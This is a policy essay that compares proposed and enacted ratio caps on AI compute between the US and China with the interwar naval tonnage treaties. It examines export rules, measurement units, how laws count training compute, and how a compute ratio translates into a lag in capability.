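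Only the reference party can keep the cap from rising, by limiting its own growth. China could not make the United States stop expanding, and American companies would have strong commercial reasons to continue. In the late 1930s, Britain could likewise have kept the German allowance small by keeping its own fleet small, but that was too risky with Japan and Italy building warships as well.

Absolute caps avoid the problem because they do not depend on how many chips anybody owns. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation, published a draft agreement that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under monitoring. The 100-day run worked out earlier, at 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be 35 times the limit in either country, even if the American chip stock doubled.

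The leading country would give up more under such a limit, because everyone could train up to the same size and it would lose its lead in the largest training runs. A treaty can set both a ceiling and an order of strength, as the Washington treaty did when it gave each navy a fixed tonnage in an agreed proportion to the others. For compute, this would mean a fixed limit on the American stock and a percentage of that limit for China. China would also not have to forecast the American stock, because the treaty would state the number to which its percentage applied.

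### Five American baselines

The American ratios for AI chips contain no ceiling of this kind. They also take their percentages of very different things.

| Measure | Percentage | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 50, 25 and 7 | One company's AI computing power worldwide |
| Moolenaar's letter, August 2025 | 10 | Total US compute |
| Export rule, January 2026 | 50 | US purchases to date of the same chip |
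| Phillips-Robins and Tan's target, April 2026 | 11 to 12.5 | Total US compute |
| H.R. 8306, April 2026 | 110 | The best chip China makes in volume |
| H.R. 8306, aggregate limit | 5 | AI hardware located and used in the US |

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, set its percentages as shares of each company's own AI computing power. An American cloud company with the rule's broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and a group of close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. Such a company could therefore build more abroad if it built more at home. The rule also set an absolute cap for most countries outside the group, equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 2025 to 2027, and gave China no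 allocation. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

The limit in Moolenaar's letter to the Commerce Department is closest to the second baseline of 1935. His 10 per cent was a share of all the compute in the United States, and the Chinese total included both imported and home-made chips. Germany had promised to limit its own building, but Moolenaar proposed to enforce his limit only by approving or refusing American exports. If Chinese factories made enough chips to pass 10 per cent by themselves, refusing every export licence would not keep China under the limit.

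The letter also asked for an "ever-widening gap in AI compute" between the two countries. Under a fixed ten-to-one ratio, the gap can widen only in absolute terms.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan, writing in AI Frontiers, use the same baseline with a slightly more generous ratio. They put the current American lead at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and suggest aiming for 8 or 9 to 1 so that American companies can make some sales. They would let exports match the quality of China's latest widely available chips. They chose "widely available" so that a Chinese company could not raise the limit by showing a few excellent prototypes.

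Moolenaar turned a similar idea into a U.S. House bill, the *SCALE Act* (H.R. 8306, 2026). Its best-known provision reverses the naval arrangement. No chip sold to China could exceed 110 per cent of the performance of the best Chinese chip, so the limit would rise with China's progress, not America's. The Chinese chip would count only if it were in steady production, in quantities that could meet at least a quarter of the demand from buyers in China and the other countries the bill covers. If no Chinese chip qualified, the limit would be zero and the United States would refuse all applications.

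According to Phillips-Robins and Tan's figures, Nvidia's H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, which they treat as China's best chip, so the H200 would fail the 110 per cent test. Each year's limit must be at least as high as the last, unless the Commerce Secretary tells Congress in writing that a specific threat to national security requires a reduction. The 1935 agreement had no similar rule to keep its baseline from falling.

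The bill also has an aggregate limit, at half the level in Moolenaar's letter. The Commerce Department would by default deny any licence that took the combined AI hardware of the covered countries above 5 per cent of the American total. The covered countries' share includes chips abroad that their companies can use remotely, but the American total includes only hardware physically in the United States and intended for use there. A Chinese company's rented chips in Malaysia would therefore count towards the limit, while an American company's data centre in Norway would not count towards the baseline. The naval baseline was broader, because Australian and Canadian warships counted as much as British ones.

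### The 50 per cent rule in numbers

The ratio that the US government adopted uses a narrower baseline than any of the proposals. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, a company can apply to sell China certain chips up to the level of the H200. It must show that total exports of that chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have bought for use in the United States, measured in total processing performance. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application.

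The agency wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The 50 per cent test does not compare those capabilities, because it leaves out the chips China makes, the chips it already has, and every American chip of a different model. The test is also cumulative, so its baseline does not fall when old chips wear out, whereas the naval baseline fell when Britain scrapped a ship.

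CNAS calculated that the rule would allow China about 890,000 H200-equivalents. It estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, and that AMD had sold enough of its MI325X, the other main chip affected, to equal another 97,000. It assumed that 85 per cent of these, or about 1.8 million, had gone to American customers, and halved that number to get China's share. If the government licensed every kind of chip eligible under the rule, the figure would be 2.3 million.

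Phillips-Robins and Tan say that the rule could allow sales of up to 2 million H200s. American customers would first have to buy 4 million, twice what CNAS thought Nvidia had sold in total. CNAS expected little further growth, because American buyers had moved on to better chips. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from another think tank, expected the allowance to rise by about 150,000 a quarter at first and then level off. In either case the allowance stops growing, so for an ageing chip the 50 per cent ratio works as an absolute cap on exports.

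The effect of 890,000 chips on the balance depends on how many each country already has. IAPS describes sales on this scale as doubling China's access to AI compute, which implies that China now has about 900,000 H200-equivalents. If the American lead is 10 to 1, the United States has about 9 million. If China bought everything the rule allowed, it would have about 1.8 million, and the lead would fall to 5 to 1. If both countries started with twice as much compute, the same purchase would reduce the lead to 6.7 to 1.

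The proposals look very different on the same assumptions:

| Limit | China's allowed total | Room for imports now |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent of US purchases of each chip | No limit on the total | 890,000 |
| 8 to 1 | 1,125,000 | 225,000 |
| 9 to 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 per cent of US compute | 900,000 | None |
| 5 per cent of US compute | 450,000 | None (already 450,000 over) |

So the rule with the 50 per cent figure allows about four times as many chips as an 8 to 1 target, and the bill that would "crowd out" Chinese chipmakers with American products would at first allow none. The smaller results depend heavily on the starting estimate. If the true lead were 12 to 1, Moolenaar's 10 per cent would allow 150,000 chips, and if it were 9 to 1, China would already be over the limit.

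Growth changes the picture again. Suppose the American stock triples in a year to 27 million, and China adds the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS expected its factories to make in 2026. Without imports, China would have 1.29 million and the American lead would be 21 to 1. With the full 890,000 imports, it would have 2.18 million and the lead would be about 12 to 1. (This leaves out smuggling, rented chips and the retirement of old ones.)

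Critics of the rule can point out that China would end the year with about 70 per cent more compute than it would have had without the sales. Defenders can reply that China would still be further behind than when the year began, even after buying every chip it could, but the critics' comparison is the better test of the rule because the American growth would happen either way. CNAS similarly says that a widening lead would reduce the harm from the exports but not remove it.

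The year of tripling would also loosen the stricter limits. Without imports, China's share would fall to 4.8 per cent, just below the 5 per cent limit in H.R. 8306, so the bill would begin to allow some exports. An 8 to 1 target would by then allow China about 3.4 million H200-equivalents, more than it would have after importing everything the 50 per cent rule allows. A limit tied to total compute starts out tighter than the January rule, which stays fixed, but loosens as the United States builds more compute.

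The January rule would work much more like a true ratio if the government extended it to each new generation of chips, because every new model would bring a new baseline. If China could buy an amount equal to half of everything the United States added that year, it would get 9 million H200-equivalents, and the US lead would fall to about 2.6 to 1. Chip factories might not be able to supply that many, but the starting lead of 10 to 1 would still soon stop mattering, because most of each country's stock would be recent purchases, made at a ratio of two to one. Whether Congress allows newer chips into the scheme is therefore more important than the percentage.

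### Where the rules stood in December 2026

The January rule remained in force. In November, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released normally confidential licensing records. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The records, dated 11 May, listed these as approved but not shipped.

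The number is close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, but this may be a coincidence. The cap applies to each model separately, and the records include at least 225,000 chips from AMD. By CNAS's figures, the cap on AMD's MI325X would be equivalent to only about 41,000 H200s. Perhaps American customers had bought many more of AMD's chips than CNAS thought, or the licences also covered other models. Otherwise the agency approved more than its rule allowed. It had the discretion to do so, and CNAS had warned in January that the rule stated current policy and was not a hard constraint.

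AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, states that Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and that several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, and a cap on imports does not constrain a country that wants to import less than the cap allows.

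Whether the chips in Hong Kong count depends on how a baseline is worded. The January rule limits exports, so it would count them as soon as they left for Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China. H.R. 8306 counts hardware that is installed in a covered country or accessible to its companies, so it may not count chips in a warehouse.

PolicySoup's legislation-tracking page, *H.R. 8306 (119th) Bill Overview*, lists the bill as still in committee. The Commerce Department had not adopted Moolenaar's 10 per cent or the 8 or 9 to 1 target.

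Congress was closer to passing a limit that uses no ratio. In early December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200. The ban would keep the 50 per cent rule confined to older chips, whose baseline has nearly stopped growing.

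## What is counted: tons, submarines and chips

Germany's 35 per cent was a share of tons of displacement, the weight of the water a ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and everything aboard. Before 1922 each navy measured displacement by its own national system. A warship can weigh thousands of tons more when it leaves port full of fuel than when it returns nearly empty, so governments comparing fleets had to agree on what load to include.

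According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the obvious method of measuring tonnage was to weigh every ship with an agreed fraction of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. The Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed more fuel than ships built for the Mediterranean, such as Italy's. If fuel counted, an American ship of a given tonnage would have less weight left for guns and armour.

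The negotiators settled on standard displacement, which included the crew, ammunition, stores, provisions and drinking water but left out fuel and reserve boiler water, so no ship ever sailed in that condition. This measure made comparisons fairer but not completely fair, because American ships still needed hulls large enough to hold their fuel, and the weight of those hulls counted.

The rules also left room for interpretation. The treaty let navies add 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship to protect it against air and submarine attack. The United States applied this allowance to two battlecruisers it was converting into aircraft carriers, and listed them at 33,000 tons although they displaced 36,000. It could defend this as a reading of the treaty, whereas Germany and Japan gave false figures for some of their ships.

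The London treaty of 1930, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, measured submarine tonnage differently, leaving out lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water as well as fuel. It exempted from its limits surface warships of 600 tons or less, and ships of up to 2,000 tons if they were slow, lightly armed and had no torpedoes. An old battleship could also be excluded from the count. Britain kept the *Iron Duke* for training on condition that it removed most of the side armour and enough boilers to limit the ship to 18 knots. A cap on compute stocks would need similar rules for clusters too small to count and for chips that are old or broken.

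### One total, several navies

Even a perfect definition of a ton does not determine what kind of fleet a country builds. Here are two ways to spend 100,000 tons:

| Ships | Battle fleet | Raiding fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships of 35,000 tons | 2 | 0 |
| Cruisers of 10,000 tons | 3 | 5 |
| Destroyers of 1,500 tons | 0 | 20 |
| Submarines of 500 tons | 0 | 40 |
| Total ships | 5 | 65 |

The raiding fleet could attack merchant ships in dozens of places at once, though it could not fight British battleships. It resembles the fleet that the Admiralty planner Edward King feared most.

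Paragraph 2(d) of the 1935 notes dealt with this by applying the 35 per cent limit to each category of ship as well as to the total. A 100,000-ton fleet held to the proportions of the Commonwealth's treaty limits would have about 43,700 tons of capital ships, 11,200 of carriers, 28,200 of cruisers, 12,500 of destroyers and 4,400 of submarines. The submarine tonnage would be enough for eight 500-ton submarines instead of forty.

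Germany accepted the category limits only "in principle". A future general treaty could let it exceed 35 per cent in one category if it gave up the same tonnage in others. Without such a treaty, Germany needed Britain's agreement to any change. The 1936 treaty set no category totals, so Germany still needed that agreement.

The breadth of a category also affected what Germany could build. Under paragraph 2(e), Germany could treat cruisers and destroyers as one category for as long as other important naval powers did so, although it preferred two. Based on the treaty totals, two categories would give it 118,650 tons of cruisers and 52,500 tons of destroyers, enough for 11 large cruisers and 35 destroyers of the sizes in the table. With a single category of 171,150 tons, it could put all of the tonnage into 17 large cruisers or 114 destroyers.

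A percentage of tonnage rarely equals a whole number of ships. Germany's share of capital ships was 183,750 tons, enough for five battleships of 35,000 tons and a quarter of a sixth. Under paragraph 2(g), the two governments would settle such cases "by common accord", so that Germany could use its full tonnage without any "substantial or permanent departure" from the overall ratio, but the notes gave no formula for doing this. Rounding up to six battleships would have put Germany 26,250 tons over its share, an excess equal to about 6 per cent of its total allowance for all ships. A cap on compute would hardly need a rounding clause, since a single chip is a tiny part of a national stock.

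### The submarine clause

Submarines had their own rule in paragraph 2(f). Germany had a right to as much submarine tonnage as the whole Commonwealth, but promised to stay at 45 per cent unless it decided that circumstances required more. By the treaty totals, the three percentages came to:

| Share of Commonwealth submarines | Tons | Boats of 500 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 35 per cent (the general ratio) | 18,445 | 36 |
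| 45 per cent (Germany's promise) | 23,715 | 47 |
| 100 per cent (Germany's right) | 52,700 | 105 |

The extra submarines still counted towards the 35 per cent total, so Germany had to give up other ships to have them, but not many. Going from 35 per cent to full parity in submarines took 34,255 tons, slightly less than one battleship, and allowed 69 more submarines.

To go above 45 per cent in submarines, Germany had to notify Britain and hold a "friendly discussion" first. Under the Foreign Office text, the German government judged for itself whether it needed more submarines, and it did not need British consent to build them. Germany could therefore go ahead even if the two governments failed to agree, whereas the 35 per cent stood if they failed to agree about another category or about building by other countries. Germany invoked the submarine clause in 1938.

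A ratio between submarine fleets was also a poor measure of the danger. Battleships mainly existed to fight other battleships, so comparing their tonnage made some sense. Submarines mainly sank merchant ships, and destroyers and other escorts defended against them. The number of submarines Britain owned had little to do with how many merchant ships it had to protect or how many escorts it had. Yet that number set the German limit, so if Britain had built more submarines, Germany would have been entitled to more too.

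### Seven ways to measure compute

No treaty has yet defined the equivalent of a standard ton for AI. The candidates measure different things:

| Unit | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Physical chips | Differences between models of chip |
| TPP | Speed of arithmetic, weighted by the length of the numbers | Memory, connections between chips, software |
| Memory bandwidth | Speed of moving data between a chip and its memory | Speed of arithmetic |
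| H100-equivalents | Chips converted into a number of Nvidia H100s | Whatever the conversion leaves out |
| Electrical power | Electricity a data centre can draw | How much computing each watt yields |
| FLOP per training run | Operations used to make one model | The number of runs, and all use after training |
| Compute spent on running models | Operations used to produce answers and do tasks | How much computing went into making the model |

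TPP is the closest measure to standard displacement, because it puts unlike machines on one scale by a fixed convention. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers used. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. A chip that does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP at both lengths.

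The choice of unit can change a ratio considerably. In AI Frontiers, Phillips-Robins and Tan put the H200's lead over Huawei's 910C at 50 per cent in memory bandwidth, against 32 per cent in processing power. Suppose the United States had only H200s and China only 910Cs, and a treaty held China to 35 per cent:

| Measure | Ratio if both have equal numbers | 910Cs allowed per 100 H200s |
|---|---|---|
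| Number of chips | 100:100 | 35 |
| Processing power | 100:76 | 46 |
| Memory bandwidth | 100:67 | 52 |

At the same percentage limit, China could have 50 per cent more chips under the bandwidth measure than under a simple count. The country with the weaker chips would want the measure on which its chips score lowest.

The better measure depends on the work. To generate text, a chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) from memory, so bandwidth often limits its speed. Training involves more arithmetic on each piece of data fetched, so processing power usually matters more.

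A company may apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security to sell a chip to China only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. But for its 50 per cent rule, the agency adds up chips by TPP alone. Similarly, the Washington treaty limited a new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns but measured the fleet only in tons.

A treaty could instead apply its percentage to each measure separately, as the 1935 notes did with categories of ship. China would then have to stay below 35 per cent in both processing power and bandwidth, which in the example would allow it 46 chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also applies two measures separately, but with fixed thresholds. Its rules cover any cluster with more computing capacity or more memory (1,280 gigabytes)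 than 16 H100s. Nine chips as fast as an H100 but with twice its memory would be covered.

Electrical power is an attractive measure because large data centres need substations and cooling, which are hard to hide. But if Chinese chips did half as much computing per watt as American ones, 35 per cent of the American power supply would give China only 17.5 per cent of American compute. China could then double its compute within the limit by designing more efficient chips.

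Limits on training runs don't require deciding how much each chip should count, but proposals differ widely on where to set them. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed, only four specify limits, and these would prohibit training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the four combine a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP with a limit on computing speed, one at 10¹⁹ operations a second (roughly 10,000 H100s) and the other at 10²⁰ (roughly 100,000). A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 116 days at the higher speed, even if the chips always ran at full capacity. It would take more than three years at the lower speed, so in practice that speed limit would constrain developers before the FLOP limit did.

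None of these training limits covers the compute that developers use to run models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found the same gap in existing law, where thresholds depend on training compute and none attaches a duty to running a model. It lists ways to get strong capabilities from a model below the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further for particular tasks) and letting a model compute for longer on each answer. A cap on the compute stock covers both training and running models, because the same chips can do both.

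### How the law counts a training run

The most detailed counting rules are in laws that impose duties above a threshold of training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its provider must test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's law, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and mainly requires transparency. Anyone drafting a ratio between training runs would face the same questions about how to count compute.

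The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two methods. One is the calculation from chips, speed and time set out earlier. The other, for some large language models, is an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, but they are the interpretation the Commission enforces. They differ from SB 53 mainly in how much they spell out:

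| Item | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data (text or images made by AI) | Making it counts if the data are private, including discarded samples; not if they are public | No rule |
| Training on another model's outputs | Making private outputs counts; training the other model does not | No rule |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Do not count | No rule |
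| Who is responsible | The company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market | Whoever trained it or started its training |

A developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the computing for all 100. The rule on computing used to train other models is much looser. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, then 2 × 10²⁴ to generate answers with it and 5 × 10²⁴ to train a small model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The small model's official total is 7 × 10²⁴, below the European threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model trained with almost thirty times as much computing.

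New York's original law tried to close this gap by also covering models made by distilling a frontier model, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment in March 2026 removed that provision and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

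Fine-tuning another company's model raises a different problem, because both companies have contributed to the result. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Under SB 53, a model's compute includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning, but a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that makes small changes to another developer's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside that definition.

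The Commission lets developers estimate the size of a training run by any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. If two developers reported training runs in a ratio of 35 to 100, and each figure could be off by 30 per cent, the true ratio could be anywhere from 19 to 65 per cent. This tolerance is acceptable for deciding whether a company should file a safety report, but far too wide for deciding whether a country has broken a treaty.

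Developers have trouble with the estimates even when they follow the official formula. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, estimated how fast the chips ran on a large model from measurements on a small one. For one stage of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs), the estimate was 35 per cent of top speed, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points. *Limite 1B* (2026) compares the training compute of several small models, but the figure for its own model leaves out reinforcement learning, and the figure for one competitor covers only a middle stage of training. It discloses these differences, but a treaty could not use a ratio between figures that cover different stages of training.

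Counting FLOP can also give a different result from using TPP. The Commission counts every operation equally, however many bits each number has. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and its chips do twice as many operations a second, a run of the same length counts as twice as many FLOP, but its TPP multiplied by time stays the same.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators have no independent technical way to confirm the totals that developers report. Even a verified total would not show that the limit was set at the right level. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats that as a separate question, because inspectors might prove that a training run stayed below a limit without knowing whether the limit reduced the risk.

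### Who is charged with rented chips

Each warship belonged to one government, but an American company can own a chip that is housed in Malaysia and used by a customer in China. A ratio cap therefore needs a rule for deciding whose total the chip counts toward.

The laws on training compute assign it to the developer. The European formula counts the chips a company uses, whether it owns or rents them, and the company's duties do not depend on whether it has an office in Europe. SB 53 likewise depends on who trained the model, regardless of where the chips were. This makes sense for a rule about one model, because somebody must know how much computing went into it.

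Export rules start from the chip instead. The January 2026 rule counts a chip towards its 50 per cent limit if the exporter sends it to China or Macau. For sales elsewhere, the agency normally refuses a licence if the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in China. An applicant must also list any intended remote users located or headquartered in China or several other countries. A Chinese company that rents time on chips already in Malaysia adds nothing to the 50 per cent count, but it would add to the total under H.R. 8306.

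Counting chips by use instead of ownership can change the ratio a lot, because a rented chip may move from one side to the other. Suppose American companies own a million chips and Chinese companies own 350,000, or 35 per cent. If the Chinese companies rent 50,000 of the American chips, the ratio by ownership is still 35 per cent, but the ratio by use is 400,000 to 950,000, or 42 per cent. A rule that added the rented chips to China's total without subtracting them from the American one would give 40 per cent.

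Counting chips by use rather than ownership fits the purpose of a ratio cap better, since a party can train a model on chips it does not own. But use is harder to track, because a rental contract can begin or end in a day. A treaty could average use over several months, though a developer might then rent a great deal of compute for one short training run and stay within its average.

### Is there a submarine clause for AI?

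A close equivalent would be a kind of computing that makes up little of the total, has its own looser limit, and matters more than its size suggests. None of the AI rules and proposals discussed above contains such a limit, and some treat a small category more strictly. The draft treaty would prohibit further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new ones. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier California bill, SB 1047, set a lower threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶.

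The closest equivalent to the submarine clause now in force is the European list of computing that does not count toward a model's official total. Experiments can teach researchers how to train all their later models with less computing, and a large model can pass on much of its ability to another through distillation, but the computing used for the experiments or the large model is not fully counted in the total of the model that benefits. These exclusions are more like the London treaty's exemption for ships under 600 tons than the submarine clause, because German submarines used up part of the overall allowance.

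Governments negotiating a ratio might well ask for a direct equivalent of the 1935 submarine clause, most likely for military and intelligence work. The capped party could argue that it needed parity in this one area for its own defence, and the reference party might agree because the number of chips looked small. Comparing like with like would then fail as it did in 1935, because chips that one government used for cyberattacks would threaten the other country's hospitals and power grids, and the number of chips the other country used for its own attacks would be a poor guide to how well it could defend them.

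Limits by category would also be harder to apply to chips than to ships. A battleship cannot be converted into submarines, but the same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. Computing is categorised by use, so enforcers would need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. A single cap on the whole stock avoids this problem, but it leaves the capped party free to choose its own mix, as Germany would have been with one total for all its ships.

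## Whether a share of compute fixes a share of capability

Because compute is only a proxy for what AI systems can do, a country with 35 per cent of the compute may have much more than 35 per cent of the capability. Capability is hard to express as a percentage, so it is easier to start by asking how many months or years the capped party would lag under a given ratio.

### From a ratio to a time lag

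The calculation uses effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute). Suppose the reference party's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and the capped party always has a share r of it. L years ago, the reference party had 1 ÷ gᴸ of what it has now. The capped party is therefore L years behind when:

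r = 1 ÷ gᴸ, so L = ln(1 ÷ r) / ln(g)

If effective compute grows threefold a year, a party held to 35 per cent is about 1.0 years behind, and one held to 10 per cent is about 2.1 years behind. If it grows tenfold a year, the party held to 10 per cent is exactly one year behind.

Recent estimates of growth are higher still. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that effective compute grows about 25-fold a year.

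| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag at 35 per cent | Lag at 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11.5 months | 25 months |
| 4.1-fold (compute alone) | 9 months | 20 months |
| 10-fold | 5.5 months | 12 months |
| 25-fold (compute and algorithms) | 4 months | 8.6 months |

The same ratio gives a shorter lead when progress is faster. If a government accepted a 10 per cent ratio to get a two-year lead, and growth then rose from threefold to 25-fold a year, its lead would shrink to less than nine months, even if the other side never exceeded its share.

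The formula assumes that both parties have equally efficient algorithms, that growth is steady, and that both split their compute the same way between research, training and use.

### Better algorithms

To measure efficiency, Ho and colleagues first worked out how much capability rises with compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since Meta trained the models in each generation by the same recipe. They then attributed any improvement in leading models that compute didn't explain to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the range ran from no gain to a fiftyfold gain, mainly because the results differed between Llama generations.

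A capped party with 35 per cent of the reference party's compute could match its capability if its algorithms were 2.9 times as efficient. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, that is a seven-month research lead. A party with 10 per cent would need a lead of about 15 months. A cap on compute therefore gives the capped party a strong reason to invest in algorithms. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* restricts research as well as training runs, because the models that can be trained with a fixed amount of compute keep getting better.

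A lead in algorithms is hard to keep because good ideas spread quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scores about four points higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

Navies had more time to adjust to new designs than AI developers have to adjust to new training methods. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in 1906 with ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four, made older battleships obsolete, but the first German ships of the type entered service only in 1909. A new design also did not improve ships already afloat, whereas a better training method can make every chip a country already owns more valuable as soon as its developers adopt it.

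Researchers disagree about how much of the gain in efficiency depends on scale. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without particular refinements, which together made less than a tenfold difference. A much larger gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with Transformers, the type behind most current language models. This gain grew with scale. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one.

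Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they took as typical of notable models in 2023, and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Most of it came from switching to Transformers and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data, both of which help large developers more than small ones. For a developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been as little as twentyfold.

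The lag depends heavily on whether algorithms improve with time or with scale. If they improve with time, the capped party needs less compute each year to train a given model, and with a 10 per cent cap it is 8.6 months behind. If most of the improvement comes from using known algorithms at a larger scale, the capped party has to wait until it has as much raw compute as the reference party once had, and the lag is 20 months, as in the 4.1-fold row of the table. A larger developer may also discover improvements sooner, since some of them look unimpressive in small experiments.

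The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are long extrapolations. The figures also leave out reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, and DeepSeek, with far fewer chips than OpenAI, copied it within months in R1.

### How far behind the followers are

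The United States and China provide a rough test of the formula. In AI Frontiers, Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American lead in compute at about 10 to 1, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Seven months is much closer to the 8.6 months the formula gives with improving algorithms than to the 20 months it gives without them. The test is rough because the 10 to 1 figure is for 2026, while the lag is an average over several years.

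The gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones is a related measure, since Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it found the last date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from resampled data and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This is a generous test, and the average lag rose to six months when the open model's main score had to be higher than the leading model's.

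The measured gap also depends on the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, or standard AI tests. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private results are probably more accurate.

A negotiator might care more about particular skills than about an average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed models. A British government institute had found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and the Chinese developer MiniMax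 combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Some followers have done better than the general rate of progress would predict. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, came within two points of GPT-5 in Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5 appeared. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, about 9 per cent of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ it estimates for GPT-5. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would still have been about 43 per cent of GPT-5's total after that interval. Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative, so error may explain some of the difference. Any remaining difference would mean that Moonshot's methods were unusually efficient, or that some of the useful computing was done elsewhere and is not counted in its total.

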